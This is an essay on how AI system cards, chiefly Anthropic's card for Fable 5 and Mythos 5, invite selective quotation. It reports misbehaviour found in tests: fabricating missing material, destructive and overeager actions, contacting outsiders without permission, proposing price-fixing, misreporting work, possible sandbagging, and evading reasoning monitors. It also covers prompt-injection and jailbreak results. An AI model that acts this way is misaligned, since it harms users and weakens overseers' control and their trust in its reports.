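# Features of frontier AI system cards that invite selective quotation

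## What a system card is and how its findings reach the public

A system card is a report in which an AI developer describes what a new model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, what safeguards surround it and why the developer decided to release it. The developer decides what to include and usually publishes the card online when the model comes out. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card", while Google publishes similar material as a "model card". People who do not read the card learn about its findings from the developer's announcement or the news. Someone has already chosen which findings to repeat there, and that choice can mislead readers even when every repeated sentence is true.

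Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, is a good example. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it. The card opens with an executive summary that states the conclusions in prose. The chapters that follow cover catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts on a computer by itself, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's possible welfare, and benchmark performance.

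Anthropic explains in the card's introduction that it ran some tests on Mythos 5 and others on Fable 5, depending on context, so a score quoted without the name may belong to a configuration that the reader cannot get. It also says that scores for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself.

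### From model card to system card

The system card developed from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper for a January 2019 conference, proposed that whoever releases a trained model should attach a one- to two-page record. It suggested nine headings, from the model's intended use to caveats and recommendations, and named seven kinds of reader, including policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions.

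Commercial face-recognition systems had made far more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women, than on others, and this became known only after the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups, so that a good overall figure could not hide poor results for some of them.

The term "system card" came from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for a document that explains how the parts of a machine-learning product interact, since one product may contain many models. Meta's first system card, announced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta hoped that both experts and non-experts would understand it. It also warned that adding or deleting a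 single word or phrase could invalidate a technical explanation, a risk that applies to every later summary of a card.

OpenAI brought the name "system card" to generative models. According to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), it began a limited preview of its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. It accompanied the preview with a document on "Risks and Limitations". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to that document, in a file named "system-card".

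OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* followed in March 2023. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *GPT-4* put its length at 60 pages. More than 50 experts had helped OpenAI probe the model. The card covers two versions: GPT-4-early, with minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, which customers got. OpenAI is often describing the early version when it discusses risks, and it says the launch version is much safer in most cases. An accurate quotation about "GPT-4" from the card could therefore describe a version customers never used. OpenAI also said that it had "cherry picked" its examples to illustrate particular harms, and that one example could not show the breadth of a problem.

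System cards have never had a standard structure, and *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that this will confuse adopters who want to compare products. The paper sorts the usual contents into four kinds: an overview with intended uses, details of the model and its data, evaluation results, and limitations with known biases. Meta's own cards continued to describe the ranking systems behind Facebook and Instagram for general readers. A frontier model's card has the same name but is much closer to a record of a release decision and the evidence for it.

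### Who reads the cards

Customers read system cards to find out what could go wrong in their own products. In *System Cards Go Hard*, a post on the testing company Promptfoo's blog, Fakier recommends them to developers for learning a model's quirks and what precautions it needs. Fakier also jokes about spending three hours on 169 pages about a model one does not use. Hospitals and schools have a harder time finding out what could go wrong. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), they cannot see clearly what risks a model has, how its developer tested it, or what changed between versions, partly because the information is scattered across cards, papers and blog posts.

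Samadi (2026) observes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that researchers compare test methods and journalists need an account of risk that they can cite. Regulators have begun to require similar disclosures. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that the state's SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a "transparency report" before or at deployment.

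Some commentators read the cards so that others don't have to. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that his first post on any new frontier model is traditionally a reading of its system card. This one ran to 319 pages, so he glossed over whatever had changed little since the previous cards. That is sensible, but it means that even people who follow an unusually patient reader see only a selection of the card's contents.

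### From test result to news story

A finding can take six forms on its way to the public, and someone decides what to keep at each step. It starts as a test result, then becomes an entry in a table, a passage in a section of the card, a sentence in the executive summary, a line in the launch post (the developer's announcement of the model, for customers and the press), and finally part of a news story.

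One test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows how much detail a quotation can leave out. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, and each pair asks for the same thing from opposite sides. Another Claude model grades whether both sides got answers of similar depth and quality, whether the answers acknowledge other views, and whether the model refused. Anthropic ran the test both through its programming interface (the API) and on claude.ai, where the model also follows standing instructions. Three measures in two settings give six numbers for each model.

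Anthropic (2026) reports most of these results on its Transparency Hub, a website that condenses each system card into what the company calls "accessible highlights". On similar treatment of both sides, Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the API and 99.0% on claude.ai, compared with 86.2% and 95.7% for its predecessor, Sonnet 5. It also refused less often in both settings. On acknowledging other views, it scored higher than Sonnet 5 on claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%) but lower through the API (41.4% against 45.7%).

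Suppose this result goes from the system card's table all the way to a news story. Whoever lays out the table can print all six numbers or only the even-handedness scores. The writer of the section decides which changes to explain, and according to Samadi, this is also where a score on one test starts to turn into a claim about the model in general. The executive summary may have room for one sentence and the launch post for half of one, which a reporter on deadline may repeat. The story could correctly report that "Anthropic's new model scores 97.9% for political even-handedness," but a company that builds on the API would not learn from that sentence that the model had become less likely to mention the other side's view.

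Anthropic did report the decline on the hub, a few lines below the headline figure. Its choice of which everyday safety tests to summarize there is harder for a reader to notice. The summary for Sonnet 5.5 covers politics and honesty, while the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October 2026, covers elections and the model's safety as an agent. Anthropic refers readers to the full cards for the rest, but anyone who uses only the hub is comparing the two models largely on different tests.

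### Selective quotation and a test for it

Selective quotation means repeating a true statement from a document while leaving out findings in the same document that would change a reader's conclusions. It differs from a false statement, which anyone can refute by checking the card, and from non-disclosure, where the developer never ran the test or never published the result, so readers can't find it. A reader can correct a selective quotation by finding the missing passage in the card. How easy this is depends on how the developer arranged the document.

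Every quotation omits something, so the definition needs a threshold. One usable threshold is whether a reasonable reader would revise the claim after seeing the omitted result.

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases Model B to replace Model A and sends both the same 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of them about self-harm. It counts the responses that give no harmful help. It also sends each model 1,000 harmless requests and counts how many it refuses.

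| | Self-harm requests handled harmlessly (of 100) | Other harmful requests handled harmlessly (of 900) | All harmful requests handled harmlessly (of 1,000) | Benign requests refused (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 (96%) | 870 (96.7%) | 966 (96.6%) | 4 |
| Model B | 82 (82%) | 895 (99.4%) | 977 (97.7%) | 5 |

The launch post reads: "Model B is our safest model yet, with 97.7% of harmful requests handled safely, up from 96.6%." Both figures are right, but the post leaves out the first column of the table. Seeing that column would make a school reconsider using the model as a chatbot for its pupils, and would give pause to most people who had taken "safest" to mean safer all round, so the post fails the test. The post also leaves out the last column, where refusals rose from 4 to 5 in 1,000, but this is ordinary brevity because hardly anyone would change their mind on learning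 it.

The table illustrates most of the terms that a reader of system cards needs. The fall from 96% to 82% is a regression, a result on which the new model does worse than an earlier model from the same developer. The 97.7% is an aggregate score, which combines results from several categories. It rises here because the 900 other requests outweigh the 100 about self-harm. Model A's line is the comparison row, which gives another model's score on the same test. Without it, readers could not see the regression. Over-refusal means refusing a benign request. It counts as a fault because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

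A confidence interval is a range around a measured score that shows how far chance in the sampling could have moved it. If the 100 self-harm requests are a random sample of such requests, the usual 95% interval is about 73% to 88% for Model B and about 90% to 98% for Model A, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. Chance can more easily explain small differences. Anthropic reports on the hub that Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of 300 legitimate questions about elections, which is one question, while the older Haiku 4.5 refused none. Anthropic rightly puts this difference within the margin of error.

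Whether a partial quotation misleads depends on the claim it is used to support. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk (the risk that it does harm by behaving in ways nobody intended) as "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Quoting only the first half to argue that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe probably misleads nobody. But the second half matters if the argument is that a customer can replace the old Sonnet with the new one without reconsidering the risk.

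Quoting an outdated card is a borderline case of selective quotation. In its June card, Anthropic rated alignment risk for Fable 5 as "very low". In August it raised its general estimate to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain, and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses the new wording. Quoting the June rating today would give a wrong impression, but the quotation would be out of date rather than selective, because the correction appears in other documents.

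### Why motive is left aside

None of this requires an intent to mislead. In the invented case, the launch post had room for one line, and its writer picked the number that covered the most requests, which is a defensible choice. Mistakes can also distort what the public hears. When Anthropic published the Fable 5 card, the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", although the section it summarized gave it as "very low". The company corrected the summary on June 25, sixteen days after the card's date. It is hard to see a motive for the error, since it made the model look slightly worse than Anthropic thought it was, but anyone who quoted the summary before the correction passed on a judgement that the company did not hold.

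Some customers suspect that companies write system cards to serve their own interests. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025), a report from the Dutch school Fontys ICT, dismisses the cards as "glossier summaries" that serve regulators and the brand and put legal defensibility ahead of guidance for users. That may be true of some cards, though outsiders can seldom establish it. Anyone with a card can, however, check whether it reports a decline next to the average that would otherwise hide it.

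## Length, separate documents and the placement of regressions

System cards have grown longer, so it takes readers more time to find the passage that a selective quotation leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-4 card was 60 pages long in 2023. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 was about twice that length, and its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than five times as long.

| System card | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
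| GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 |
| Claude 4 | 2025 | about 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | about 148 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2026 | 319 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | 77 (as reported) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | 14 (model card) and 217 (safety report) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | no fixed count (web sections) |

These counts measure slightly different things. Anthropic's recent cards include long chapters on benchmarks and model welfare. Google splits its material for Gemini 4 Argon, its frontier model of autumn 2026, between a model card that Mowshowitz calls "compact" and a much longer safety and security report. OpenAI publishes the GPT-6.2 card on its website with a separate web page for each topic, so its length in pages depends on how it is printed.

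### How long the Fable 5 card takes to read

The Fable 5 card has about 581,000 characters of text. Assuming six characters per word, including the space, that is roughly 97,000 words, the length of a novel. An adult reading 240 words a minute would need about six and three-quarter hours to finish it. At the pace in Fakier's joke about spending three hours on 169 pages, the card's 319 pages would take five hours and forty minutes. Both estimates are rough. The text includes web addresses and a seven-page table of contents, which readers usually skip, but the card also has dozens of charts, which take time to read and add few characters.

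Most news stories about a model appear on the day of its release, which is usually also the day the card is published. The Fable 5 card would take a reporter about six and three-quarter hours to read without a break. Unless the developer sends the card in advance, reporters have to base launch-day coverage on a small part of it. The obvious choice is the executive summary, which has some 900 words, about 1% of the card, and takes less than four minutes to read.

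Few people need all 319 pages. The alignment chapter takes up 119 of them and the benchmark chapter 56. The chapter on harmful requests, which covers self-harm, child safety and elections, is only 17 pages long, and a school or counselling service could read it in about twenty minutes. But reading selectively works only if the findings that matter to readers are in the chapters where they expect them.

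### Where the regressions are

The table below lists sixteen results from the chapters on harmful requests, agentic safety and alignment (pp. 70–216) in which the new model did worse than an earlier Claude model. The comparison is usually with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that only selected partners could use, or Claude Opus 4.8, the latest Opus model on general release at the time. Anthropic measured most of these results on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 is the same model underneath. Page numbers refer to the June 11 version.

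| Page | What got worse | Wording in the card | In the executive summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | "a regression on API compared to Mythos Preview" | Yes |
| 88 | Refusing malicious coding requests | "complied slightly more frequently" | No |
| 89 | Refusing harmful tasks when operating a computer | "slightly lower than Claude Mythos Preview" | Indirectly |
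| 94 | Resisting hidden malicious instructions while coding | "we are investigating this regression over Mythos Preview" | Indirectly |
| 97 | Resisting hidden malicious instructions in a browser | "remains behind Claude Mythos Preview (2.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.5%)" | No |
| 109 | Carrying on with misbehaviour that a tester has written in the model's name | "above both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8" | No |
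| 113 | Reckless tool use | "a slight regression relative to both" | The behaviour, but not the decline |
| 117 | Contacting outsiders without the user's permission, and whistleblowing | "noticeably higher than Mythos Preview" | No |
| 120 | Illegible reasoning text | "clearly elevated" | Yes |
| 122 | Support for user autonomy, and "admirable behavior" | "small regressions" | No |
| 132 | Conduct in a simulated vending-machine business | "a partial regression in Fable 5's alignment" | No |
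| 132 | Destructive actions in coding sessions | "an apparent regression in this domain" | The behaviour, but not the decline |
| 145 | Inventing material that is missing from a request | "behind Claude Mythos Preview (94%)" and two Opus models | No |
| 153 | Owning up to failures when summarizing code | "a small regression compared to Opus 4.8" | No |
| 155 | Checking a faulty command from a colleague | "shows regression compared to Opus 4.8" | No |
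| 161 | Overeager workarounds when operating a computer | "a slight regression on the rate of overeager behavior" | The behaviour, but not the decline |

A stricter reader could make the list longer. For example, Fable 5 refused political requests more often than other recent Claude models (p. 83), and Mythos 5 contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure more often than Opus 4.8 did (p. 143).

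The executive summary states two of the sixteen declines outright. It covers two more indirectly, by placing the model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on "coding and computer-use safety tests". That description fits the tests with hidden instructions but not the test on page 88, where Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious coding requests and both older models refused more than 95%. Three more declines involve reckless or destructive actions, which the summary mentions without saying that they have become more common. The other nine are missing, although the summary says that the model's behaviour is, overall, "slightly behind Mythos Preview".

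Twelve of the sixteen are declines from Opus 4.8, the model that ordinary customers already had. Some will matter less in practice than in the test. For example, the safeguards on Fable 5 may catch many of the malicious coding requests. In the browser test, hidden instructions succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5 with the safeguards then in use, but in none with an updated set that Anthropic planned to deploy.

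The result on page 145 is harder to dismiss. Anthropic gave each model 500 requests that referred to something absent, such as an attachment that the user had named but not attached. The model should ask for the missing item. Mythos 5 did this or something similar 82% of the time, so it invented material in about 18% of cases, three times the rate of Mythos Preview. Every request in this test had something missing, so the figure is not the share of ordinary requests that go wrong. Still, a company that wants a model to process incoming documents would want to know about this result, and the executive summary doesn't mention it. Anthropic explains on the same page that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. This also raised its score on knowledge questions, so a reader could quote that score without realizing that the same tendency led the model to invent material.

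### Why they are hard to find

All sixteen results are between pages 79 and 161, a quarter to halfway through the card. The headings are of limited help because they name the kind of behaviour tested but don't show whether it got better or worse. Some results also appear under unexpected headings. The regression on reckless tool use is under "Inappropriate uncooperative behavior", next to over-refusal, and the one on user autonomy is under "Character traits". Illegible reasoning is in a section on "Behavioral factors relevant to reliability of our assessment".

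No single search term finds all sixteen passages. Searching the file for "regression" finds nine and misses the other seven, where Anthropic uses phrases like "slightly lower" or "clearly elevated". There is nothing wrong with these phrases, and "clearly elevated" is if anything blunter than "slight regression".

The same search would also lead to a passage on page 102, where Anthropic printed Claude Mythos Preview's review of a near-final draft of the alignment chapter. Anthropic had asked the model to compare the draft with the company's internal discussions, and its verdict was favourable. The review lists the regressions as "destructive actions, prefill susceptibility, reasoning legibility, and evaluation awareness", but the word "regression" does not appear on the pages that measure the last three. (Prefill susceptibility is the behaviour in the table's entry for page 109, and evaluation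 awareness means suspecting that a situation is a test.) The review also discloses that people at Anthropic had expected some of the regressions as likely side effects of decisions to improve the model in other respects, and that the chapter does not explain those decisions. A customer might well want to know this, but would probably not look for it in an AI model's review of a draft.

Within a paragraph, regressions tend to appear between more favorable results. A single sentence on page 113 reports a clear improvement on over-refusal, a tie on following explicit constraints, the regression on reckless tool use, and then that Mythos 5 "remains well below Claude Sonnet 4.6 there". In the self-harm section, the first table covers single messages, and every model in it responds harmlessly more than 99% of the time. The table for longer conversations is on the next page, and it shows appropriate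 responses falling from 70% for Mythos Preview to 54% for Mythos 5 when neither model has standing instructions. The sentence that discusses this drop then gives the 96% that Fable 5 reached on claude.ai, where it has standing instructions.

Readers need these qualifications. Mythos 5 contacts outsiders without permission more often than Mythos Preview, but about as often as Opus 4.8, so a company moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 has no decline to worry about in this respect. Quoting "noticeably higher" without the rest of the sentence would also be selective, in the other direction. But when one sentence contains both findings, it is easy to quote only one of them.

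Several of these results also have no number in the text. On pages 113, 117, 120 and 122, the scores appear only as bars in a chart, often with the vertical axis cut off below the maximum score of 10. A writer looking for numbers to quote will find many for the benchmarks but none for reckless tool use.

Distance between related results matters as well, because several small declines may point to a larger one. Anthropic tested whether the model goes too far in pursuit of a user's goal in at least three ways:

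- In the automated behavioural audit, one AI model puts another through about 2,900 simulated investigations, and a third model scores the transcripts. This is the source of the "slight regression" in reckless tool use on page 113.
- In the test on page 132, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive, such as deleting files, and cut each one off just before that point. It then let each model carry on for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8 and did so on a larger scale, although such behaviour was rare in absolute terms.
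- In the test on page 161, the model gets an impossible task on a computer, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. It should report the problem. An overeager model writes the missing email itself and sends it.

Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 in all three. A reader who saw only one of these results could reasonably dismiss it as slight, but together they suggest a general tendency, as Anthropic itself concludes on page 161. The last two results are almost thirty pages apart, and the computer test comes right after several pages on how the model reasons about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

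The alignment chapter begins with a list of key findings (pp. 99–101) about as long as the executive summary. According to the list, the model takes reckless or destructive actions "at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8" and is more likely than other recent Claude models to continue misbehaviour written in its name. Reading both summaries takes less than ten minutes and reveals roughly half the declines in the table. The declines missing from both include the invented attachments, the hidden instructions in browsers and the vending-machine simulation, in which Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices.

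### Are regressions hidden in appendices?

The Fable 5 card reports its regressions in the body, next to the tests that revealed them, and not in the appendix, where a developer who wanted to hide bad results would probably put them. The appendix starts on page 307 and contains detailed results from interviews about how the model sees its own circumstances, and a blocklist that Anthropic used when running the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

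The charge is stronger against OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 card, which puts results for the less prominent versions of the model in an appendix. OpenAI sorted these results by model rather than by how flattering they were, so this is hardly concealment, but a customer who uses one of those versions has to look in the appendix for its results.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's card for those models opens with a list of highlights that includes several unwelcome findings. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also changed which high-risk requests the models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that people could more easily talk them out of their safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading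 monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, credits it for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly.

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon also opens with an executive summary, and Mowshowitz quotes its admission that Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching several of the company's danger thresholds. He still found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant, and displaying a score prominently does little to help readers who can't interpret it.

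OpenAI's list shows that a card can state regressions at the top without taking up much space, but readers cannot tell from the list alone whether it covers all the important ones. In his account of the later sections, Mowshowitz mentions at least one other decline, a slight drop on some biology tests. The drop is probably no cause for alarm, since those tests measure a dangerous capability, though he wonders whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

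### Splitting results across documents

Even within one card, a reader may have to gather the evidence on a single question from many pages. The Mythos 5 card, for example, covers in several places whether people can still monitor the model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. On page 210 Anthropic says that technical errors had exposed a small part of this reasoning to supervision during training, and refers the reader to a section that begins on page 52. Examples of garbled reasoning from training are on pages 106 and 107, and the audit result is on page 120. Tests of whether the model can hide a harmful task from a monitor begin on page 202. On page 216 Anthropic concludes that the model is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but about as easy as Mythos Preview or slightly easier. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic prints just before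 this conclusion, is less optimistic.

Readers of the card often have to look in other documents. Anthropic refers them to its launch post for its reasons for blocking certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. It refers them to a February 2026 risk report for its worry about speeding up AI development in general, and to a separate risk update on Mythos Preview for how it monitors the model's use inside the company. Explanations of individual tests are in the cards for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In the June 11 version, some links to the Opus 4.8 card lead to a Google Docs address instead of the published file.

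Older cards are also a poor way to check for regressions. Anthropic warns repeatedly that its scores for earlier models may differ from those in earlier cards, because it keeps updating the tests. For this card, it replaced a set of requests about violence and switched to a newer model to grade the coding test on page 88. These changes are sensible, but they mean that a reader cannot directly compare scores in the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 cards and has to rely on whichever older models Anthropic chose to retest.

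OpenAI divides its material differently. In November 2026, the updates listed on its *Deployment safety* page included a "GPT-6 Cyber System Card", an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card dated October 29, and another October update covering both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A reader looking for Luna's current test results would have to find the original card and both October updates, then work out which figures were still valid. GPT-6.1 Terra appears in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, despite its different number and name.

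An addendum comes out sooner than a new card would and leaves the original record intact. A summary on the web, like the highlights on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, reaches people who would never open a card. But every extra document is another one that readers may not read, which makes it easier to quote selectively by accident. Someone can read the whole original card, quote it fairly, and still miss a decline that the developer reported in an addendum three months later.

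### Would shorter cards help?

The best defence of long cards is that they disclose more. The table of regressions above exists only because Anthropic ran the tests and published the results, including those of outside testers. A developer that ran half as many tests would have fewer regressions to report and would look safer. The number of regressions in a card is therefore a bad way to rank developers, and critics who used it that way would give developers a reason to test less.

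Google's two documents for Argon show what a short card tends to leave out. Mowshowitz approves of the division, and a reporter can read fourteen pages on launch day. By his account, though, the model card's results on safety, tone and refusals amount to "number is better". The limitations it lists are those of frontier models in general, plus occasional slowdowns and timeouts. It reports only that the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave "satisfied required launch thresholds". Mowshowitz's more troubling conclusions, such as that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, come from his reading of the long report. A reporter could quote the short card accurately and still give the public a more favorable impression than Google's own evidence supports.

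Some models have been released without a card, at least at first. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card only weeks later. OpenAI never published a separate card for GPT-5.4 Pro, so customers had to guess how far the results for the standard GPT-5.4 applied to the stronger version. Missing cards can't be quoted selectively, but they don't help customers either. Although a regression on page 145 of a long card is hard to find, one patient reader can find it and tell everyone else.

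## Executive summaries and launch posts

Most people who want to know about a model will read the executive summary or the launch post rather than the full card. In these, the developer describes its measurements in words. The Fable 5 card contains hundreds of scores, many with a margin of error, but Anthropic gives none of them in the executive summary. Instead, it describes the model as "far ahead" of one predecessor on some tests and "slightly behind" another predecessor on other tests.

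The words "similar" and "comparable" appear seven times in the summary in one form or another, and they cover very different findings:

- On cyberattack tasks, Fable 5 performs "similarly" to Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 does the work. The safeguards detect such a request and pass it to the older model.
- On harmful requests sent as single messages, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time and Opus 4.8 97.46%. "Similarly" here means a gap of less than half a percentage point.
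- On attacks against a model that is carrying out a task, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Compared with Opus 4.8, its rate of failure was eleven times lower in one test and thirteen times higher in another.

None of these uses is false, but a reader who has only the summary cannot tell them apart.

Replacing the adjectives in an executive summary with numbers would also cause problems. In one test of long conversations about self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 58% of the time. Without an explanation of the test, that figure would suggest that the model fails almost half the people who come to it in distress, which Anthropic did not measure. An adjective can reflect the judgement of people who have read the transcripts, but readers cannot check it without finding the right table in the body of the card.

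### Self-harm conversations

Single messages about suicide or self-harm cause recent Claude models few problems. The declines are in the long conversations, in which another Claude model plays the user, following a description that Anthropic's policy experts have written. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well from beginning to end. These are the results for long conversations in section 4.3 of the card:

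| Model | Through the API, without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not offered there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | not offered there |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

The margins of error are wide, so the exact order of the models in the first column is uncertain. But the policy experts who read the transcripts also found Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, advice that Anthropic describes as clinically contested, and it was more likely than Mythos Preview to offer a diagnosis the user had not mentioned.

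In the summary, Anthropic acknowledges "some regressions" in this area and says they "were largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt". That prompt contains Anthropic's instructions to the model on claude.ai, its consumer service. Companies that build on the API write their own system prompt or use none, so the updates don't help people who use Fable 5 through a counselling service's chatbot or a companion app.

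It does not help children either, because Claude.ai is open only to adults. Children who use the model with Anthropic's permission must be using another company's product. Anthropic requires companies that serve minors to add safeguards, and at the end of its discussion of self-harm it encourages API developers to apply protections comparable to its own. It leaves that advice out of the summary, although developers who read only the summary need it most.

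For users of claude.ai, "largely dealt with" fairly describes the score, since 96% is the best result in the table, but it fits the individual behaviours less well. The new system prompt made the substitution advice and the unrequested diagnoses less common, but only partly reduced the model's tendency to support users in avoiding professional help. The model's tendency to tell users that self-harm works as a way of coping was "less responsive to system prompt steering", and Anthropic says it may have to address this in training. Mythos Preview did this about as often, so it isn't a regression, but few people would guess from the summary that the problem remained.

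Anthropic also relies on the claude.ai system prompt elsewhere in the chapter, reporting that it reduced problems with advice on illegal drugs, child safety, eating disorders and deceptive election messages. API customers should therefore keep the first column of each table in mind throughout the chapter.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions for the model, for example by writing in an email that the model should forward the user's other messages to a stranger. In section 5.2, Anthropic reports results for four settings.

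| Setting | What the figure measures | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Writing code | Share of attempts that succeed, with safeguards | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer | Share of attempts that succeed, with safeguards | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% |
| Browsing the web | Share of attempts that succeed, with safeguards | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

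Lower figures are better. In the last three rows, the Opus 4.8 figures are for the model with extended reasoning on, and the safeguards are the ones in use when Anthropic published the card.

In the summary, Anthropic singles out only the result in the first row, Mythos 5's record score on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI models. The benchmark no longer separates recent Claude models very well, since a single attack succeeds against each of these three only 0.1% of the time. Anthropic explains that its models have been near the maximum for several releases and that it keeps reporting the test partly because it has found no good replacement. On the following page, it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security". In the other three settings, the attackers refine their methods as they learn what works, which is closer to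 what a determined criminal would do.

The summary also places Mythos 5 between the two older models on coding and computer use, which fits these results but understates the improvement for most customers. After a company moves from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, about a fifth as many attacks succeed when the model writes code, and about an eleventh as many when it operates a computer.

The summary omits browsing, where the same company would be worse off. At least one attack succeeded in 25 of the 129 browsing scenarios, compared with 5 for Opus 4.8. Browsing is also where a model is most likely to encounter text planted by a stranger. Someone who read that the model had set a record on prompt injection could easily conclude that it was now safer to let it browse the web.

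The test favoured the attacker, who had ten attempts at each scenario and could tailor them to it. The updated safeguards Anthropic planned to deploy stopped all of these attacks, so the omission would matter mainly to customers who started using the model before those safeguards arrived. The summary could have described both the problem and the fix in one more sentence.

### The launch post

In its launch post, Anthropic introduces Fable 5 as a powerful model "that we've made safe for general use". In the post's one paragraph on alignment, Anthropic reports that the level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and refers readers to the system card for the full results. The post does not mention the regression on self-harm.

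In the alignment chapter's key findings, Anthropic reports that reckless behaviour is more common in the new model than in Opus 4.8. In the executive summary, Anthropic mentions the behaviour but omits the comparison. Anthropic doesn't mention reckless behaviour separately in the launch post, where it is presumably part of the overall level that is "similar to that of Opus 4.8". The key finding and the launch post can both be true, because the overall level combines many kinds of behaviour. But a customer who read only the launch post would have no reason to check whether the new model needs tighter permissions than the old one.

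The launch post also omits the summary's remark that Mythos 5 is slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment. The omission matters to the cybersecurity partners who had been using Mythos Preview, though not to most customers, who never had access to it. In the same post, Anthropic invites those partners to upgrade to Mythos 5, which it says they will find "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, Mythos Preview in most cases" and much cheaper.

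The word "low" can also cause confusion. In the launch post, it describes how much the model misbehaved in simulated conversations. When Anthropic rates alignment risk in the card, it is judging how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. The two ratings are not interchangeable, because a model could misbehave fairly often in small ways and pose little risk of catastrophe, or the reverse.

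Anthropic is more forthcoming about the weaknesses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the launch post than in the executive summary. In the summary it calls breaking them "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In the post it adds that the UK AI Security Institute made progress during brief testing towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards on any task. According to the card, the institute's testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic also admits in the post that the safeguards will block some harmless requests, and it may give this so much space because customers were bound to notice.

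Whether leaving out self-harm makes the launch post selective depends on which sentence a reader takes from it. The claim about misaligned behaviour refers to a particular assessment, so a result from a different test doesn't contradict it. "Safe for general use" is much broader. In context, it is mainly about preventing misuse in fields like cybersecurity, but a charity that runs a support line would probably take it to include conversations with people in distress, and would want to see the 58% result before signing a contract. Lack of space doesn't justify the omission well, since the post also describes how Fable 5 plays Pokémon.

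### The Simula review

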